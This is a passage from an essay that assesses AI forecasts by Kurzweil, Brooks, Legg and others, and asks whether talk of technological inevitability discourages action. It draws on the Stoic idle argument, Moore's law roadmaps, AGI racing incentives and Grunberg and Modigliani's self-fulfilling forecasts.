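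Luu, who scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7% for accuracy, also studied what accurate forecasters do differently. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Those who did well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge at 50%, knew one field in depth and learned from their errors. Those who did badly applied a single big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia but acknowledges that he picked the accurate forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered people who were just lucky.

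### How the sceptics did

On 1 January 2018 Brooks, who co-founded a company that has sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given date, and he wrote many in response to promises he thought were inflated. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that they had held up well and that he had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic.

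He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, which annoyed some readers in 2018. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models won general acceptance in 2023, though he says he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year.

Predicting that something will happen "no earlier than" a date is easier to get right than predicting that it will happen "by" that date. If an invention has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, someone who says it will not come within ten years has a 74% chance of being right without knowing anything about it. Such a prediction is also correct if the invention never arrives. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100% for similar reasons, since Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims.

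Brooks has trouble with definitions too. He predicted that, before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo appears to offer this already. Brooks (2026) argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that its cars are not really driverless, because remote staff can give a car instructions when it has trouble. The argument has some merit. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for a person to confirm that they could go. But few passengers would say the car had a driver, and Kurzweil's critics would not have let him defend a prediction by reading it so strictly.

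Other cautious forecasters have recently made large errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected progress a little too soon, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

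The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, generated by one of its internal models. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict when an insight will come, and had added that its age suggested it would not be proved soon. The proof supports their main point, that insights come without warning, and shows that this makes pessimistic predictions unreliable too.

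Benjamin Todd has an interest in this verdict, because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow as well. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The pessimists underestimated what AI could do on tests, but they have so far been right about its wider effects.

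### Where the AI dates stand in late 2026

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither specified a definition or a test, and no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Legg has kept close to his old date. On 25 November he put the probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Legg's DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years.

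An outside panel gives much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that this happens this century, which superforecasters gave an 80% chance. Including the other 20% would push their median later.

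"Already here" and 2050 are 24 years apart, and the choice of milestone could account for most of that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the same panel when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. Experts answered 2030 and superforecasters 2028, so changing the question alone moved the same people's answers by about twenty years.

But definitions don't explain why Hassabis's date is roughly twenty years earlier than the panel's, because his standard is about as demanding. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could work out general relativity. He and the panel must therefore disagree mostly about the pace of progress. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, and one of its shorter-term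 forecasts was soon out of date. Its members expected AI to manage software tasks of between three and four hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it reached three hours in April. Hassabis runs a company that benefits if people believe him, but he also sees systems that the panel had not seen.

Forecasters who follow AI closely keep changing their predicted dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one member of the AI Futures Project lists median dates for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. A year later, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to replace even the best human AI researchers during 2027. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, forecasters' timelines generally got shorter in 2023 and 2024, longer in 2025 and shorter again in 2026. Because forecasters are reacting to the same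 news, agreement among several of them on a year supports that date less than it seems to.

### What a correct date would show

If AI that nearly everyone accepts as human-level arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the right year thirty years in advance, and many people will conclude that his method works.

With enough forecasters, somebody is almost bound to be right. Suppose 40 people each pick a year at random from a span of 60. A given person has a 5/60 chance, about 8%, of landing within two years of the event on either side. The chance that at least one of them does so is

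1 − (55/60)⁴⁰ ≈ 97%

and on average about three will. If we look for the successful forecaster only after the event, finding one is no evidence that anybody could foresee it.

Kurzweil's case is better than that, because he was the best-known forecaster in the field long before 2029. The 8% figure applies to a person singled out in advance. If a sound method would come within two years half of the time, a hit would be six times as likely from a sound method as from luck. Someone who had given Kurzweil's method a 10% chance of being sound should then raise that to 40%, which is a large change but still leaves luck as the more likely explanation.

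If Kurzweil's date proved right, other forecasts would also have been about as accurate. The median date in the Armstrong and Sotala collection is 2030, so a reader who knew nothing about AI would have done as well by choosing the median. So would anyone who said "in twenty years" in 2009. Legg's forecast would be close too, but it is not independent support. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001 after reading Kurzweil.

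A correct prediction is more impressive if it was made early, because there were more years to choose from. In 1999 a plausible date for human-level AI could lie anywhere in the next sixty years or beyond. Someone who in 2025 picked a year at random between 2026 and 2035 had about an even chance of coming within two years of any arrival near the middle of that decade. A wide window makes a correct prediction less impressive for the same reason. Vinge's covers 26 years, so on a sixty-year span it had a 43% chance of including the event by luck. Kurzweil's prediction does well by this standard.

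Kurzweil does less well on the mechanism, because he was right about cheap computing but wrong about the main route to the software. Suppose a forecaster with a sound method names the right mechanism three times out of four, and a lucky one does so once in four. Naming the right mechanism would then triple the odds that the method is sound, raising the probability from 40% to 67%, while naming the wrong one would cut the odds to a third and lower the probability to 18%.

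The definition of the milestone also has to stay fixed. If a forecaster can choose afterwards among three definitions of AGI, and systems meet them in widely separated years, the chance of a lucky hit triples from 8% to 25%. The rules of the wager with Kapor prevent this for the Turing test, but no such rules exist for AGI. Some people say AGI has already arrived, and others expect it around 2050.

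Correct intermediate predictions would be the best evidence for a forecasting method, because they test it many times before the final date. Kurzweil made intermediate predictions for 2019, and most of them were wrong. If longevity escape velocity is to arrive by 2032, then well before that year adult death rates will have to be falling much faster than they have in the past. By 2030, anyone will be able to check this in national statistics.

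## The argument that determinism discourages action

A forecast can affect what people do long before anyone knows whether it was right. Critics of technological determinism have warned for decades that people who think the future is settled will stop trying to change it. Their argument has four premises:

1. People hear that a technological outcome is fixed.
2. They come to believe it.
3. The belief makes acting seem less worthwhile, so they act less.
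4. The actions they give up would have made a difference.

Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds a "rhetoric of inevitability" throughout Kurzweil's 2024 book. In one passage, an imaginary sceptic named Cassandra asks whether Kurzweil expects a neural network to exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he answers, "Correct." Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, finds the same rhetoric among people who dread AI. In his view, both they and the enthusiasts mostly presume that general AI is coming and talk as if it evolved independently of anyone's plans.

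Whether people believe the message, and whether the belief makes them act less, are questions for surveys and experiments.

The argument assumes that action would have made a difference. If an outcome will be the same whatever people do, no action could have changed it, so a critic has to show on other grounds that the outcome is open before using this argument against a determinist. The argument also does not show that determinism is false, since true beliefs can be discouraging too. A doctor may be right that a patient's disease is incurable, even if hearing so discourages her from seeking further treatment.

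Believing that an outcome is inevitable gives people a reason not to act only if their action would otherwise have changed that outcome. Being convinced that human-level AI will arrive, for example, is not in itself a reason to think that safety rules for it are pointless. Someone who stops supporting such rules because of that belief has made a reasoning mistake, and only data can show how many people make it.

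The discouraging effect of determinism shrinks at every step. If half of all people hear a deterministic forecast, half of those believe it, half of the believers act less, and half of the lost actions would have mattered, one person in sixteen gives up something useful. The loss could still be serious if some of those people run laboratories or write laws.

### The idle argument

Philosophers in antiquity already knew a version of this problem. Cicero records it in *On Fate* (44 BC) as the "idle argument", so called because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all. It concerns a sick man:

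- If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
- If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
- One or the other is his fate.
- So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He replied that some events are fated together. Laius could not be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he slept with a woman, and Milo could not be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he had an opponent. In the same way, a sick man may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result.

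The argument fails because "he will recover" does not imply "he would recover even if he did nothing". Suppose that 95% of patients call a doctor, and that 90% of those who call recover, compared with 40% of those who don't. Then 87.5% of all patients recover (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40%), and an outsider can predict a patient's recovery with some confidence. But a patient who decides not to call because of that prediction lowers his own chance of recovery to 40%.

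Determinism in the general philosophical sense is the view that earlier causes, including people's decisions, bring about every event. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will be the same whatever one does. The Stoics were determinists but not fatalists. Technological determinism is closer to fatalism than its name suggests, because the strict form is the view that technology will develop the same way whatever people choose. Chrysippus's reply doesn't work for someone who believes that, but it does work for forecasters who expect people's choices to produce the result, as Dafoe does in his account of competition between states.

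Kurzweil can also answer this argument from his model of accelerating returns, which he set out again in More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. In that model, knowledge of how to build computers grows only while people spend money on computing, so the singularity would not come if the spending stopped. A date from the model is partly a prediction that firms and governments will keep spending.

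A forecaster can assume regulation and caution in the same way. Kurzweil points out in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the harm from computer viruses has been far less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks, because people built defences. He expects a "vastly more intense" response to anything self-replicating that could kill on a large scale. His hope for a safe future therefore depends on people making that effort, and a reader who relaxed because of that hope would repeat the sick man's mistake.

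Chrysippus's reply has a gap, though. The sick man has to call the doctor himself, whereas a singularity needs only *somebody's* work. Suppose that 1,000 equally productive researchers would take 20 years to solve a problem. If one of them leaves, the rest need about a week longer. She is not a fatalist if she concludes that her work hardly affects the date. But a week may matter a good deal. By a common estimate, ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, so if the problem was how to stop ageing, her week would be worth some 700,000 lives. (The true figure would be lower, because somebody would probably take her job.)

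### Drift, excuses and habits of mind

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the classic description of societies that change without deciding to. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he described a drift in which people adopt one technology after another for narrow reasons and end up with a way of life that nobody chose. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he called the condition "technological somnambulism". Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, quotes his complaint that "we so willingly sleepwalk" through the remaking of everyday life. Winner compared new technologies to contracts whose terms people discover only after signing. He also argued that technology is a kind of legislation, since a motorway or a power grid constrains people for decades much as a statute does.

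Winner considered determinism too strong a description and preferred sleepwalking, because people haven't noticed that they have a choice. He therefore supports the claim that action would make a difference, but not the claim that a belief in inevitability stops people from acting.

The sociologist Sally Wyatt is more interested in who benefits from belief in determinism. In a 2008 chapter, *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, she objects that determinism leaves no room for human choice and absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make and use. For example, a manager can avoid responsibility for job cuts by saying that new machines require them. The excuse works as long as the workers accept it, even if the manager neither believes it nor feels discouraged by it. Workers can test the claim by looking for another employer who bought the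 same machines and kept the staff.

Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, develops these concerns into an account of how democracies lose control of technology. He describes determinism as a "governing mentality", a set of rarely examined assumptions that shapes what people discuss and decide. In his account, citizens come to think that what can be built ought to be built. The government then only helps people adapt, and nobody puts alternatives on the agenda. Because nobody is steering technology, it seems to develop by itself, which makes determinism look true.

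One of his examples is the word "agribusiness", which American officials and companies used in the mid-twentieth century to present large industrial farms as the natural next stage of agriculture. Government policy was helping to create those farms, but once the word caught on, few people debated whether they wanted them.

This circle makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Dotson acknowledges that someone who cannot get to work without a car, or a student whose rivals take stimulants to study, has good reason to feel that some technologies are compulsory. Such powerlessness may produce the belief in determinism. If so, a survey finding that believers are less politically active would not show that the belief made them passive.

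In his reply to Dotson, David Hess argues that ideas spread because people with money and influence promote them, and that changing citizens' minds achieves little while the same interests dominate politics. Campaigners for clean energy, for instance, have needed allies among unions, small businesses and technology firms to take on the fossil-fuel companies. Dotson could answer that people rarely join such coalitions if they think the outcome is settled. They can both be right, but if Hess is right, belief in determinism explains only part of the inaction.

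Another of Dotson's cases also suggests that beliefs other than determinism can discourage action. "Permissionless innovation" is the doctrine that companies should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Its supporters stress that nobody can foresee what inventors will come up with, which is almost the opposite of determinism. Yet Dotson expects permissionless innovation to have the same effect on policy, with governments standing back and citizens adapting.

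### Critics among transhumanists and technologists

In his exchange with Kurzweil, Max More, a philosopher who led an early transhumanist organisation, the Extropy Institute, warned of "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the singularity as a form of salvation and stop feeling responsible for the future. He thought the danger was greater if people expected the singularity at a specific time, and greater still if they saw it as "an inevitable result of the work of others". He already knew of a "distressing number" of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time.

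More's phrase about the work of others describes the case that Chrysippus's reply does not cover. But the people in More's example are still reasoning badly, because someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2032 has an especially strong reason to stay alive until then. Kurzweil draws this conclusion himself. Sarosiek quotes a heading from Kurzweil's 2024 book, "Diligent People Will Achieve Longevity Escape Velocity by Around 2030", as an example of proclamation in place of analysis. The heading is overconfident, but its prediction covers only diligent people.

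A predicted date can also mislead people about how much to save. Max More pointed out that someone who expects the singularity soon might reasonably spend almost everything now, while someone who expects it decades later should save. If the early date is wrong, the person who spent everything will have no savings in old age.

Max More considered the singularity highly likely but not inevitable, and expected it between 2020 and 2100. He also objected to treating humanity as a single patient. A government that delays stem-cell research for ten years may not change the long-run trend, but people will die who could have lived. Action in a particular country can therefore matter a great deal even if the overall trend is unstoppable.

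In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), the sociologist James Hughes traces the belief in inevitable progress to the Enlightenment. The Marquis de Condorcet wrote in 1795 that human progress was from then on "independent of any power that might wish to halt it". Hughes contrasts this belief with rational uncertainty, another Enlightenment inheritance. Natural selection does not guarantee any species a future, and people could destroy themselves or regress. In an earlier chapter, *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he argued that people who expect heaven or doom on earth are prone to biases, including fatalism about whether human effort can affect the outcome. He found that fatalism in Kurzweil's followers and in the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who was certain that AI would eventually lead to mass death.

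The charge fits Kurzweil's view of whether the technology will arrive, but not his view of the outcome. Joy (2000) quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Someone who considers survival that uncertain can't assume that humanity will be safe without effort. Transhumanism also doesn't require a belief in inevitable progress. In 2009 the movement's main association, Humanity+, rewrote its declaration at Bostrom's urging, and Hughes voted in favour. The new text says that "not all change is progress" and calls for heavy funding to reduce threats to human existence.

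Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at an institute that hoped to influence how AI turned out, attributed the problem to the way Kurzweil argued. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) observed that any advice of the form "do this and the singularity will go better" implies that it could go worse otherwise. Giving such advice weakens the case that a good singularity is inevitable. A forecaster making that case can therefore encourage passivity unintentionally, by leaving out whatever depends on the audience. Yudkowsky went too far in claiming that Kurzweil's worldview ruled out activism, since Kurzweil had publicly asked for safeguards two years earlier, but was right that Kurzweil's forecasts gave a student or a donor little idea of what to do.

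The investor Peter Thiel makes a similar complaint at the end of *Zero to One* (2014), which he wrote with Blake Masters. He replies that however many trends Kurzweil can trace, "the future won't happen on its own". Earlier in the book he distinguishes definite optimists, who plan a better future and build it, from indefinite optimists, who expect things to improve but don't know how and make no plans. He thinks indefinite optimists end up rearranging what others have invented, in jobs such as finance and law. Kurzweil fits neither type well, because he describes the future in detail but gives his readers no part in it. Thiel profits when talented people start companies, so he has a financial interest in giving this advice, but the distinction is still useful.

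Thiel and Dotson both dislike passivity, but Thiel wants more people to build technology, while Dotson wants more people to control it. If talk of inevitability discourages builders and would-be controllers equally, it may not change the pace of technology. Anyone who says that determinism makes people "act less" should therefore say which actions it discourages.

### Kurzweil's answer to Joy

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described feeling this effect when he read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. The book describes a world that nanotechnology has made rich and healthy, and it gave him "a sense of calm". Because he thought such progress was perhaps inevitable, he "didn't feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present" and saw no sense in staying up all night to work.

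His calm did not last. Physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, and he turned to other work. In 1999 he learned that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He reread Drexler, was dismayed by how much he had forgotten of the section on dangers, and in April 2000 published a long warning in *Wired* magazine, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Nanotechnology had calmed him when he pictured the abundance it could bring, but picturing a disaster roused him. This is one man's memory of his own moods, but it suggests that a forecast's effect depends on whether people expect to like the result, as well as on how certain it seems.

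Joy proposed relinquishment, the idea that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics above all because their products might copy themselves.

Kurzweil agreed about the dangers, which he said he had helped to bring to Joy's attention, and objected only to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He still called nanotechnology inevitable, because many separate projects were pursuing it for different reasons. But he also called for action, including professional ethics, regulatory oversight, defences designed for each technology and computer-assisted police surveillance. He supported Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines could copy themselves only by fetching instructions from a secure central server. Anyone who lost control of the machines could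 then cut off the instructions.

Kurzweil's reply shows that someone can call a whole field inevitable and still ask people to work hard on how it develops. But calling a field inevitable also implies that trying to stop it is pointless. If Kurzweil was wrong about that, his readers lost an option that could have mattered. His comparison with computer viruses is also weaker than he suggests. People were able to improve their defences after each attack because the attacks rarely killed anyone. An intense response to a lethal pathogen may come too late if it starts after the pathogen's release.

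Kurzweil has kept to this position. In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), he writes that it is "very difficult to usefully restrict" any fundamental AI capability, yet calls better governance and social institutions the most important way to keep AI safe. He recalls that most people around him when he was growing up assumed nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he takes its absence as proof that people can handle dangerous technologies. Their assumption was also a confident belief in inevitability that has so far proved wrong, but he does not apply that lesson to superintelligence. He could reply that a nuclear war starts only if someone decides to attack, while AI advances as long as companies keep doing what is profitable.

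### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom concedes even more to the determinist in his answer to the critique. He expects the important capabilities to arrive eventually, and proposes influencing the order in which they arrive. In 2002 he put forward the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up the development of those that protect against them.

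Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 20 years and the defence against it in 25. If each unprotected year carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, the risk over the five-year gap is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Funding that brings the defence forward by four years cuts the risk to 3%. Both technologies arrive either way, so believing they are inevitable is no reason to withhold the money.

The principle depends on people being able to change when technologies arrive. Someone who thinks that every technology has a fixed year, or that technologies must come in a fixed order, cannot accept it. It also requires funders to know which technologies protect people and which endanger them, and many do both. Kurzweil's example is an AI that is general enough to stop a nuclear attack but could also be used to launch one.

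### Stopping or steering

Some determinists reply that the harm comes from false hope, because people who try to stop a technology that cannot be stopped have less time to make it safer. More argued this in his reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He put the chance of a worldwide halt at practically zero, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical, economic and military value. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, since only responsible people would observe it. He wanted people to work instead on defences against engineered diseases and rogue AI.

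The argument can hold even if campaigners have some chance of stopping a technology. Suppose a technology carries a 20% risk of disaster, and campaigners can use their limited resources either to try to stop it or to make it safer. A 2% chance of stopping it would lower the risk to 19.6%, while safety work that removes a quarter of the risk would lower it to 15%. Trying to stop it is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 25%.

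But the same calculation shows that a mistaken belief in inevitability could lead campaigners to choose the worse plan, as it would if stopping had a 40% chance of success and they thought it had 2%. To support his low estimate, More said that governments had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, although most states have never acquired them. A halt also succeeds only if many people join it, so it becomes less likely to succeed when people hear that it can't. The choice is also rarely all or nothing, because a delay can give people time to make a technology safer.

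### Fast progress, slower effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), agree with the determinist that AI is a transformative technology and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. By "technological determinism" they mean the belief that superintelligence will transform society by itself and overcome every obstacle. Their definition covers only the claim that technology shapes society, not whether anyone can control how technology develops.

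They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's harshest critics. Those critics focus on slowing AI because they too assume that institutions will hardly matter once the capability exists.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They think the sceptic is right about the obstacle but should also ask whether people can make trials faster. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, an AI that discovers drugs instantly saves three years. Halving the length of the trials saves another three and a half, but somebody has to redesign the trials and change the rules, so a sceptic who treats those rules as fixed also discourages action.

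Their position depends on institutions being able to hold back even a very capable AI. People who fear a runaway superintelligence doubt this and think that only slowing the technology would come early enough. Kapoor and colleagues treat the question as testable. They take their first trials, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents, as evidence that AI cannot yet do open-ended research, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They published the essay to launch a non-profit that will study these obstacles, so they have an interest in the obstacles mattering, but the example of drug trials holds regardless.

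### Which determinism the critique hits

How much a belief in determinism should discourage someone depends on what she thinks is fixed. For each of five claims, the table lists what would still be worth doing if the claim were true.

| What is fixed, whatever people do | What people could still change |
|---|---|
| The technology will arrive at some time | When it arrives, what comes before it, its design and its use |
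| It will arrive in a particular year | Its design and its use |
| It will arrive in a particular form | Its use |
| It will have particular effects on society | Only how individuals prepare |
| Everything will turn out well | Nothing that matters to the final result |

The critique largely does not apply to the first claim, which is roughly what Bostrom believes and what Kurzweil's arguments support. Someone who accepts that claim still has good reason to fund defences, regulate companies and argue about who benefits. If the claim also fixes the year, it removes one reason to act, because nobody could then speed up a cure or delay a danger. But Kurzweil gets his dates by assuming that firms will keep investing, so he has no grounds for saying that the year will be the same whatever people do.

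The critique is strongest against the claims about effects and happy endings. A company that presents job losses as a consequence of AI, when it could have retrained its staff, is making the excuse Wyatt describes. More worried about believers who had heard that medicine would save them and had stopped looking after themselves. In both cases, people give up actions that would clearly have made a difference. The critique also applies to the Mechanize founders' claim that people can only hasten full automation or wait for it. Anyone who accepts that claim will not bother to build safeguards or influence the order in which technologies arrive, although people can still do both even if automation is certain.

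Some people hear a modest claim as a stronger one. Kurzweil writes of "inevitable" machines in the same essays in which he asks for safeguards, and a reader may remember only the inevitability. He could make this misreading less likely by stating his assumptions with the date. For example, he could write that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 if companies keep raising their spending and governments allow it, and that the outcome will be safe only if people build the defences in time.

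## What dated forecasts and talk of inevitability do to behaviour

In Max More's example, a forecast led people to look after themselves less. But forecasts can also make people work harder, and sometimes the extra work helps the forecast come true, as happened in the chip industry.

### Moore's law as a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he lowered the rate to every two years. Keeping to either rate required work from several companies, because a chip factory needs printing machines, light-sensitive coatings, pure gases and measuring instruments from many suppliers. A supplier gains little by finishing a year before the others, but it may lose its customers if it is a year late.

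According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, Intel prospered in its early days partly by leaving long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Other chip makers later did the same, shifting it to equipment suppliers, universities and consortia. These organisations depended on one another but could not fully see each other's work, so they needed a common target, and Moore's law served as one. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Moore's two companies, reports that Moore and his closest associates promoted it heavily because Intel relied on other firms to keep pace. They also established the national and international roadmaps, which set out what the industry should achieve and by when.

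The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* describes an early planning workshop in Monterey, California, which aimed to make American manufacturers competitive by 1990–1993. The workshop listed topics for about 30 further workshops, from lithography (printing the circuit patterns) to packaging. The lithography group realised that new printing machines took so long to develop that it had to decide quickly to meet the 1993 goals.

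If each of 30 areas of work had an independent 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance of all 30 being ready on time would be only 21% (0.95³⁰). At 99% each, it would be 74%. A public schedule improves these odds because every supplier knows what it has to deliver and when.

A shared forecast also affects whether being on time is worth the money, so it can come true because everyone believes it. Suppose a toolmaker can spend an extra $100 million to have a machine ready in two years instead of three. The early machine earns an extra $250 million if everyone else is ready too, and nothing extra otherwise. The toolmaker should spend the money if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the others will all be ready. If all the suppliers expect a two-year cycle, they all invest and the cycle takes two years, but if they all expect three years, none of them invests and it takes three.

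Moore eventually described his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Mollick (2006) explains that companies use the law to set production goals, and meeting those goals then seems to confirm the law. But he thinks the praise for the law doesn't match its record. A target is also easier to hit if people can revise it, as Moore did in 1975. Companies can still miss a schedule because of technical problems. Intel planned to mass-produce its "10-nanometre" chips by about 2016 but did not make them in volume until 2019.

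It is hard to tell how much the schedule smoothed the trend. Kurzweil's price-performance curve starts in 1890, so a roadmap cannot explain most of it. For more recent decades, Farmer and Lafond's estimates allow a rough comparison of how long a typical shock put each technology ahead of or behind its trend. Dividing the yearly noise in a technology's cost by its yearly improvement gives about six months for transistors, ten months for computer memory and a year and a half for solar panels, whose makers had no comparable roadmap for most of the period. A shared schedule could produce this pattern, but three technologies are too few to show that it did.

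To the extent that the schedule mattered, chip generations were predictable because people had decided to keep to a plan, as they do with the Olympic Games. Kurzweil instead takes the regularity of the trend as a sign that individual decisions hardly affect it.

### Racing to be first

A forecast can also motivate rivals who would each prefer the others to fail, unlike chip makers and their suppliers, who wanted one another to succeed. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AGI is inevitable feel immense pressure to build it first, and that this pressure could bring it about. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

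Suppose four companies are each deciding whether to spend $50 billion on AGI. If AGI is feasible, each has an equal chance of winning $1 trillion, and the others gain nothing. Each company's average gain would then be $250 billion, so the investment is profitable on average if the probability that AGI is feasible is above 20%. If a forecast leads executives to raise their estimate of that probability from 10% to 30%, they will expect a profit instead of a loss. If one company drops out, the threshold for the other three falls to 15%, which makes investing more attractive to them.

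Governments may face a similar trap. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes research by Bareis and Katzenbach on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments then become locked into these visions, because investments need to produce returns and promises need to be kept.

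Fisher and Severini's argument is plausible, although belief cannot make an impossible technology possible. They do not measure how much AI spending comes from a belief in AGI, and companies also invest because customers pay for the AI they already sell. Researchers could separate the two motives by checking whether spending rises after forecasters predict earlier dates for AGI, even when sales have not changed.

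If the argument is right, forecasters have to be careful about what they count as evidence. If a well-known forecast of AGI by 2029 attracts investors, and the forecaster then cites the rising investment as a further reason to expect AGI by that date, he has counted the same belief twice.

Fisher and Severini hope that admitting how uncertain these predictions are will give governments and companies room to choose. But admitting uncertainty may not be enough to stop a race. In the example above, an executive who thinks AGI has only a 25% chance of being feasible, a sceptic by most standards, still has reason to spend the $50 billion.

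### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Warnings can lead people to prevent what they predict. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases. NASA scientists later simulated a world without that agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

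It is usually hard to tell a successful warning from a false alarm. Programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. But countries that had prepared much less also had few problems, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. Scientists could work out what the warning about ozone had achieved because they had a good model of the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI would develop without warnings about it, and historians face the same difficulty with the doomsday paper of 1960.

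It might seem that nobody can publish an accurate forecast about people who will read it and react. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that sometimes a forecaster can. Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome that follows once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if

R(f) = f

Suppose that publishing a forecast f leads to an outcome R(f), that both lie between a and b, and that a small change in f never makes R(f) jump. R(a) cannot be below a, and R(b) cannot be above b. As f moves from a to b, the difference R(f) − f therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. It must equal zero for at least one f, and that forecast comes true if it is published.

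For example, suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 if nobody worried about it. Nearer forecasts lead to stricter rules, and for each year that the published date falls before 2050, the rules delay AGI by six months:

R(f) = 2030 + (2050 − f)/2

If a forecaster publishes a date of 2030, the reaction to the forecast delays the event by ten years, so the forecast is wrong by ten years. A forecaster who allows for this reaction can publish a date that will be right by solving R(f) = f, where R(f) is the date the event happens if the published forecast is f. The solution is in late 2036.

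This does not work if people react abruptly. Suppose publishing a date before 2035 leads to a moratorium that delays AGI until 2045, while publishing a date of 2035 or later leads to no action, so that AGI arrives in 2033. Every published date would then be wrong. Even under their conditions, Grunberg and Modigliani proved only that a correct forecast exists. To find one, a forecaster has to know how people will react, and there may be more than one correct forecast. The toolmaker's suppliers could have made either a two-year or a three-year forecast come true.

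### What senators said about inevitability

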